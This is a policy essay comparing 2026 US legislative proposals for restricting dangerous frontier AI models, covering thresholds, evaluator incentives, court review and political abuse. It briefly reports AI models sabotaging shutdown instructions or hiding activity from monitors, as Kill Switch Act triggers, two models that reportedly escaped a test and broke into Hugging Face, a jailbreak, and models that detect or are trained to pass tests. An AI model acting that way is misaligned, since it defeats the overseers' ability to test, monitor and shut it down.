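The statistics would cover how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. Intelligence agencies already publish similar statistics. ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026) describes a report on how agencies use their surveillance powers, published every year since 2014. The latest edition, released in April, showed that some of this surveillance had increased, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (2026). Agencies began the report voluntarily, and Congress made much of it compulsory a year later. An annual AI report could also begin voluntarily and later be required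 by law.

If officials fail to report, De Mooy would also require them to notify an inspector general or Congress and to keep a public log of any waivers or extensions they granted instead. Agencies already publish some waivers from the government's rules on its own use of AI. If officials kept failing to report, the review would expire unless Congress renewed it.

The log is probably the most useful of these, because it takes little effort to keep and is hard to fake: the developer knows how long its own review took and could contradict a false entry. The expiry clause could backfire, because an administration that preferred informal pressure could stop reporting, let the framework lapse and go back to making phone calls. The clause would work better if it also covered requests to delay a release, so that officials had to stop making them when the framework lapsed.

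### How far self-restraint can go

Executive Order 14409, like most executive orders, creates no enforceable rights. If the President added De Mooy's requirements to it, a developer still could not sue when officials broke them. To make them enforceable, the President would have to tell the agencies to put them into regulations.

A serious commitment would have to cover both the voluntary review and is-informed letters. If officials had to follow strict rules only in the review, they would have a reason to send more letters.

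A later president can undo all of this. President Trump revoked the previous AI order in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make developers report regularly on their largest training runs, but never finished it. A finished regulation would have stayed in force until Commerce repealed it separately, though the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that Commerce would have done so quickly. CAISI, which Commerce had set up under Biden with a different name, survived.

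Without a new law, the officials who would have to follow the rules also write them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials work with some mix of published criteria, public comments and records that outsiders can eventually examine. Congress wrote many of the duties in those fields, whereas officials who draft their own tend to include exceptions, such as the VEP's exemption for purchased flaws. An AI charter would almost certainly let officials skip steps when national security required it. They may sometimes need to, but they should at least have to log each use of the exception and report it to Congress within a few days.

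## Proposed laws to govern executive restrictions

An administration can rewrite its own rules but cannot repeal a statute without Congress. During 2026, members of Congress, developers and think tanks proposed several laws that would let officials stop a dangerous model and limit how they do it. Congress does not appear to have voted on any of them by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

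### The proposals and their status

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered jobs, research and education as well as safety. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought that, as written, its ban on state AI laws made it worse than nothing.

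In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that covers only frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23, with no further action by September.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

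An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would force developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill in September, when Semafor considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Sources later told the news site Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026).

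Anthropic published its own framework on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a power to block dangerous models, which would go beyond current law and the bills then in Congress. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the bill represented the framework's proposals, but critics found it much weaker than the framework.

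Think tanks have also outlined proposals without drafting bill text. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and a congressional override. Third Way, a centre-left group, wants mandatory vetting. Dean Ball has argued that a law should cover companies based on their spending. In 2025 he also proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models.

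The table compares the proposals that go into enough detail.

| Proposal | Who can restrict a model | On what finding | Whose testing | Reasons | Time limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers, and in some cases Commerce | Facts and main reasons for a final order, a preliminary basis for a provisional one | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days; courts can review final orders |
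| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | None required before the order | Report to Congress | No expiry; reconsideration within five days, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, or a court at its request | One of four listed failures | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed | The agency must identify the failure | One option is a temporary measure that ends unless a court upholds it |
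| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce's detailed case to the court | The court decides every question afresh |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The law itself bars release | The developer has not taken part in testing | Energy Department | None needed | Until the developer complies |

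### An agency order or a court order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary issue provisional orders that take effect as soon as the developer receives them. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The order would have to describe the danger, any fix that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order.

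The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. It may see all the information the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified evidence, and the Secretary must show that the evidence is adequate. The decision is due within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written account of the facts and reasons. That order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

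Under this law, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic on June 12 what the danger was and what would end the order, and send a copy to Congress within three days. Without a final order, the restriction would have expired by July 27.

The public would have gained much less. The Secretary has to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Courts also can't review an order until it is final, unless the developer makes a constitutional claim. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence, and the public would be sure to see only the explanation for lifting it. This seems to be the bill's worst flaw, since most emergency orders will probably end in a deal within 45 days.

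Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it as arbitrary and capricious in the federal district court in Washington. Current export law rules out challenges on that ground. The court has to set a schedule within ten days. A company that defies an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let a company go to court sooner but give it fewer rights before then. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and then order action "proportionate" to the incident. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also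 petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final version. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company any reasons. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch.

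Anthropic's October draft would have Commerce ask a federal court to block the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. When experts disagree and the judge finds both sides reasonable, the judge would uphold the order under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary only has to reach a rational conclusion. Under Anthropic's draft, the same judge would have to decide who is right, and Commerce would probably lose if it could not persuade the judge.

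The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue from the omission that Congress cared more about the harm of blocking the model.

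Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that the bar should not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that the workplace comparison partly supports his view. Under workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary has to go to court, but a judge can stop dangerous work for up to five days without first hearing the employer.

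A short agency order followed by a quick court decision would meet most of the concerns on both sides. Anthropic (2026) suggests this option in its June framework, under which emergency measures could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. The FRONTIER Act could come close to this with a small amendment letting a judge review a provisional order after, for example, seven days.

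Congress could also review an order itself, as the Center for American Progress proposes, but the Constitution makes orders hard to override. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. If the President supported the order, Congress would therefore need two-thirds of both houses to cancel it. An order that lapses unless Congress extends it would avoid this problem, but Congress rarely moves fast enough to extend a justified one.

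### How much danger officials would have to show

Most American bills reserve their strongest measures for catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that they typically define these as risks of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

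Critics think this makes the power nearly useless. The FRONTIER Act also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used one model to steal $5 million from each of 1,000 companies, they would take $5 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. Commerce would have to argue that the thefts were one incident. This gap is serious because cybercrime often spreads its damage across many victims.

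The FRONTIER Act's test for imminence is also less demanding than it looks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". On that wording, the risk has to exist now, but the harm may be far off. A public model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would seem to qualify even if nobody had tried to use it that way. But the bill sets no minimum probability, so a developer can't tell whether a 1 per cent chance is "material", and a judge might read "imminent" more strictly.

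The bill also leaves open how to account for other models' capabilities, which was the main technical dispute in June. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours a developer whose competitors sell something equally capable. But the exemption for publicly accessible information excludes information that people can get only from other AI models. Anthropic could have cited the cyber weapon provision to argue that the Fable 5 jailbreak added nothing, and Lutnick could have cited the exemption to reply that the results from GPT-5.5 were irrelevant.

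The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds, but officials can act only after something has gone wrong. A model's unintended conduct must have killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. No minimum harm is required if a model has sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hidden its activity from a monitor. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so it would not have covered the June jailbreak. It might not cover the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July either. They escaped from a test but did the damage outside it, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies.

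Cimino replied to the critics that Anthropic took its threshold from California law and that the draft would leave the government's other powers, including liability and export controls, in place. He conceded it was probably time to reconsider the figures. Mowshowitz accepts that every threshold is a compromise but thinks incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have made high thresholds harder to defend.

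How high the threshold is matters less if officials can choose a smaller measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, they can restrict particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model, but they need the same finding of catastrophic risk to block one type of request as to shut the model down completely. A better law would require less evidence for narrow, short restrictions. The AI Kill Switch Act moves toward this by directing officials to consider requiring developers to be able to respond in stages, from slowing a system down or disabling one function to shutting it off.

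### Government or private testing

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on private verifiers. A developer that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years must hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier checks the developer's safety framework, monitoring and response to known risks. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this arrangement because it draws on the industry's specialists, and Commerce only has to license the verifiers and step in when the danger is extreme.

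Developers have a reason to hire a lenient verifier, and the bill guards against this mainly by licensing verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would check each applicant's methods and funding, and would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But they would also be immune from almost all lawsuits, so a verifier that was merely careless would risk little beyond its licence.

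Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence. Developers may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Bullock warned that such auditors would end up competing to offer "the least bothersome audits". That seems right, because an evaluator paid regardless of its results still depends on the developer to hire it again the next year.

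In its June framework, the company warns against "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with money from a common industry fund. Random assignment would do more than a licence to weaken an evaluator's incentive to please clients, because a lenient evaluator could not expect more work. Neither the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act nor Hashim's account of the leaked draft mentions random assignment.

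Government testing avoids this conflict of interest. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and run classified tests, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The department already handles secret work in its national laboratories. But handing over the weights would give spies a second place to steal them from, and the testers would work for the same administration that wanted the restriction. A law could provide for both private and government testing and require officials to explain any disagreement.

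The FRONTIER Act might let officials issue orders without any technical assessment. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without one, and a final order requires one only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding. The Secretary could therefore avoid assessments by never publishing methods, which is the wrong incentive for a law meant to improve on the June order. The Under Secretary, who would presumably know the subject best, must be consulted but cannot stop the order. Congress could fix the incentive by requiring an assessment within a fixed number of days after any order, whether or not Commerce has published its methods.

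### Whether release waits for approval

Under most of the proposals, a developer can release a model without prior approval. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on the model's abilities and risks before or at release. The Commerce Secretary can issue orders earlier, during development or internal use, but if the Secretary does nothing, the developer can release the model. Ball's plan is voluntary, although protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to join.

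The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Third Way's plan would both put testing before release. According to Legisletter, the bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in the federal programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. It appears to require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. The Energy Department could still delay a model by prolonging the tests, so the end date for testing would matter as much as the standard.

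Delaying a model's release harms everyone who wants the model. A company that finishes a new model every two months and waits 30 days each time will always sell models a month older than they need to be, while a foreign competitor without such a rule catches up by a month. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules would limit the wait by letting a developer go ahead if the testers run out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

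Supporters of mandatory vetting can answer that some harm happens before anyone can issue an order. This is a much stronger argument for testing open weights than for testing hosted models, which a developer can switch off in hours. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified copies of the restricted model and to later models trained largely on its answers. A company that knows about the order and acts together with the developer would have to comply, but a stranger abroad who had already downloaded the weights would not, and the bill has no way to reach them. A law could let developers sell hosted models without approval and require testing only before they publish the weights of a frontier model. Most releases would then avoid the delay, which would apply only to those that a later order can do least to control.

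### Political abuse

Officials with the power to block an AI model can also use it as a threat. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer wrote after the June order that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export powers would make companies slow their releases, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. A president could use a new blocking power just as arbitrarily, to punish a critic or to get a chatbot's answers changed. The FRONTIER Act does little to separate the power from politics, because the Secretary makes the decision and can choose the official who runs the hearing, and both serve the President.

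Supporters of a statute reply that the government already has such a power, with hardly any limits. The Cato Institute, which is usually hostile to regulation, thinks the June order strengthens the case for Congress to pass a framework. On this view, a law that requires written findings, deadlines and review by a judge would limit the government's power over developers as well as protect the public from them.

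That reply works only if the new procedure replaces the old ones. The FRONTIER Act tries to ensure this by barring all officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the new procedure. A developer could sue to stop anyone who tried. But the clause depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick justified his letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. He could write the same letter again and say that it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. To close this gap, Congress would have to extend the clause to any national security restriction on access to a model, perhaps with an exception for specific foreign customers.

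Cimino wrote that Anthropic's draft "doesn't replace" the government's national security powers or export controls. Officials could therefore follow the draft's demanding procedure, which requires persuading a judge who owes them no deference, or send another letter under export law, as Lutnick did in June. Most officials in a hurry would send the letter.

A law has even less effect on requests made by phone. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers "any action" meant to limit a model, which might include a request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. But a company that agreed to a request in order to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue over it. Mowshowitz, who supports a strong blocking power, admits that the abuse of threats is a real danger. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring officials to record every such request and report it within a few days.

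Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standard and would bar it from favouring or punishing a developer for unrelated reasons. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has no such protection. The rule would help a company in Anthropic's position argue that it had been singled out, an argument the D.C. Circuit's ruling in DJI's case otherwise weakens.

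Most of the proposals would also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, and its sponsors name California's SB 53 among the laws they have in mind. Anthropic's draft would go further and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Under that draft, if officials in Washington ignored a danger for political reasons, nobody else could act. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it agreed to rewrite part of the text. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the new version would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards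 for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

### Protection for incumbents

Large companies can afford lawyers and testers more easily than small ones. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner calls Anthropic's efforts a barrier to entry and quotes David Sacks accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". When the framework came out in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted it would bring new accusations of this kind.

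The thresholds address much of this objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that spends $200 million on AI would not need a verifier or an annual audit. The audit requirement applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million over three years. The start-up would have to publish reports and notify the government of serious incidents only if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending.

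A small company with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model below the compute threshold, and these exemptions would put the model beyond the reach of even an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it. This keeps regulation from gradually expanding to small developers, but it leaves officials no way to respond as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's framework at least allows for a change to a threshold based on capability.

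Sacks thought that Anthropic wanted strict rules to hold back its competitors. The October draft led critics to accuse the company of the opposite motive, and Hashim thinks that it wrote weak rules to protect itself from the government. Anthropic's treatment in June makes Hashim's explanation of the draft more plausible. But a company's motives are a poor guide to whether a bill is good, and Congress can keep the random assignment of evaluators from June and drop the self-certification from October.

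### Tests that are too immature for the law

Anthropic itself writes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". If testers still disagree about methods, and if models can detect when they are being tested, a law that relies on test results may give weak evidence too much authority. Companies might also train their models to pass the tests the law prescribes.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to avoid the second problem by leaving tests out of the bill. Each verifier would propose its own methods, the Under Secretary would approve them, and expert panels could advise on the licence. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there are enough independent verifiers. Anthropic's draft is much more rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argues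 that a federal law that overrides state laws should at least create rules "that can evolve in time".

Supporters can also argue that better tests may never come if the law waits for them, since few people will build a testing business until the law creates customers for it. This is probably true, but it is a reason to require tests, not to give every result legal force.

The standard verifiers would have to apply is a bigger problem than the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hacking tests and chemistry benchmarks don't measure a model's benefits, and an engineer who can break a safeguard has no special skill in weighing faster drug research against a small chance of disaster. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. It would be better if verifiers reported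 what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and left the weighing to an official who has to give reasons.

Even with today's methods, a working exploit is much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a clean test result is that it is safe. A law that lets officials act when testers find a problem therefore relies less on today's tests than one that requires every model to pass before release.
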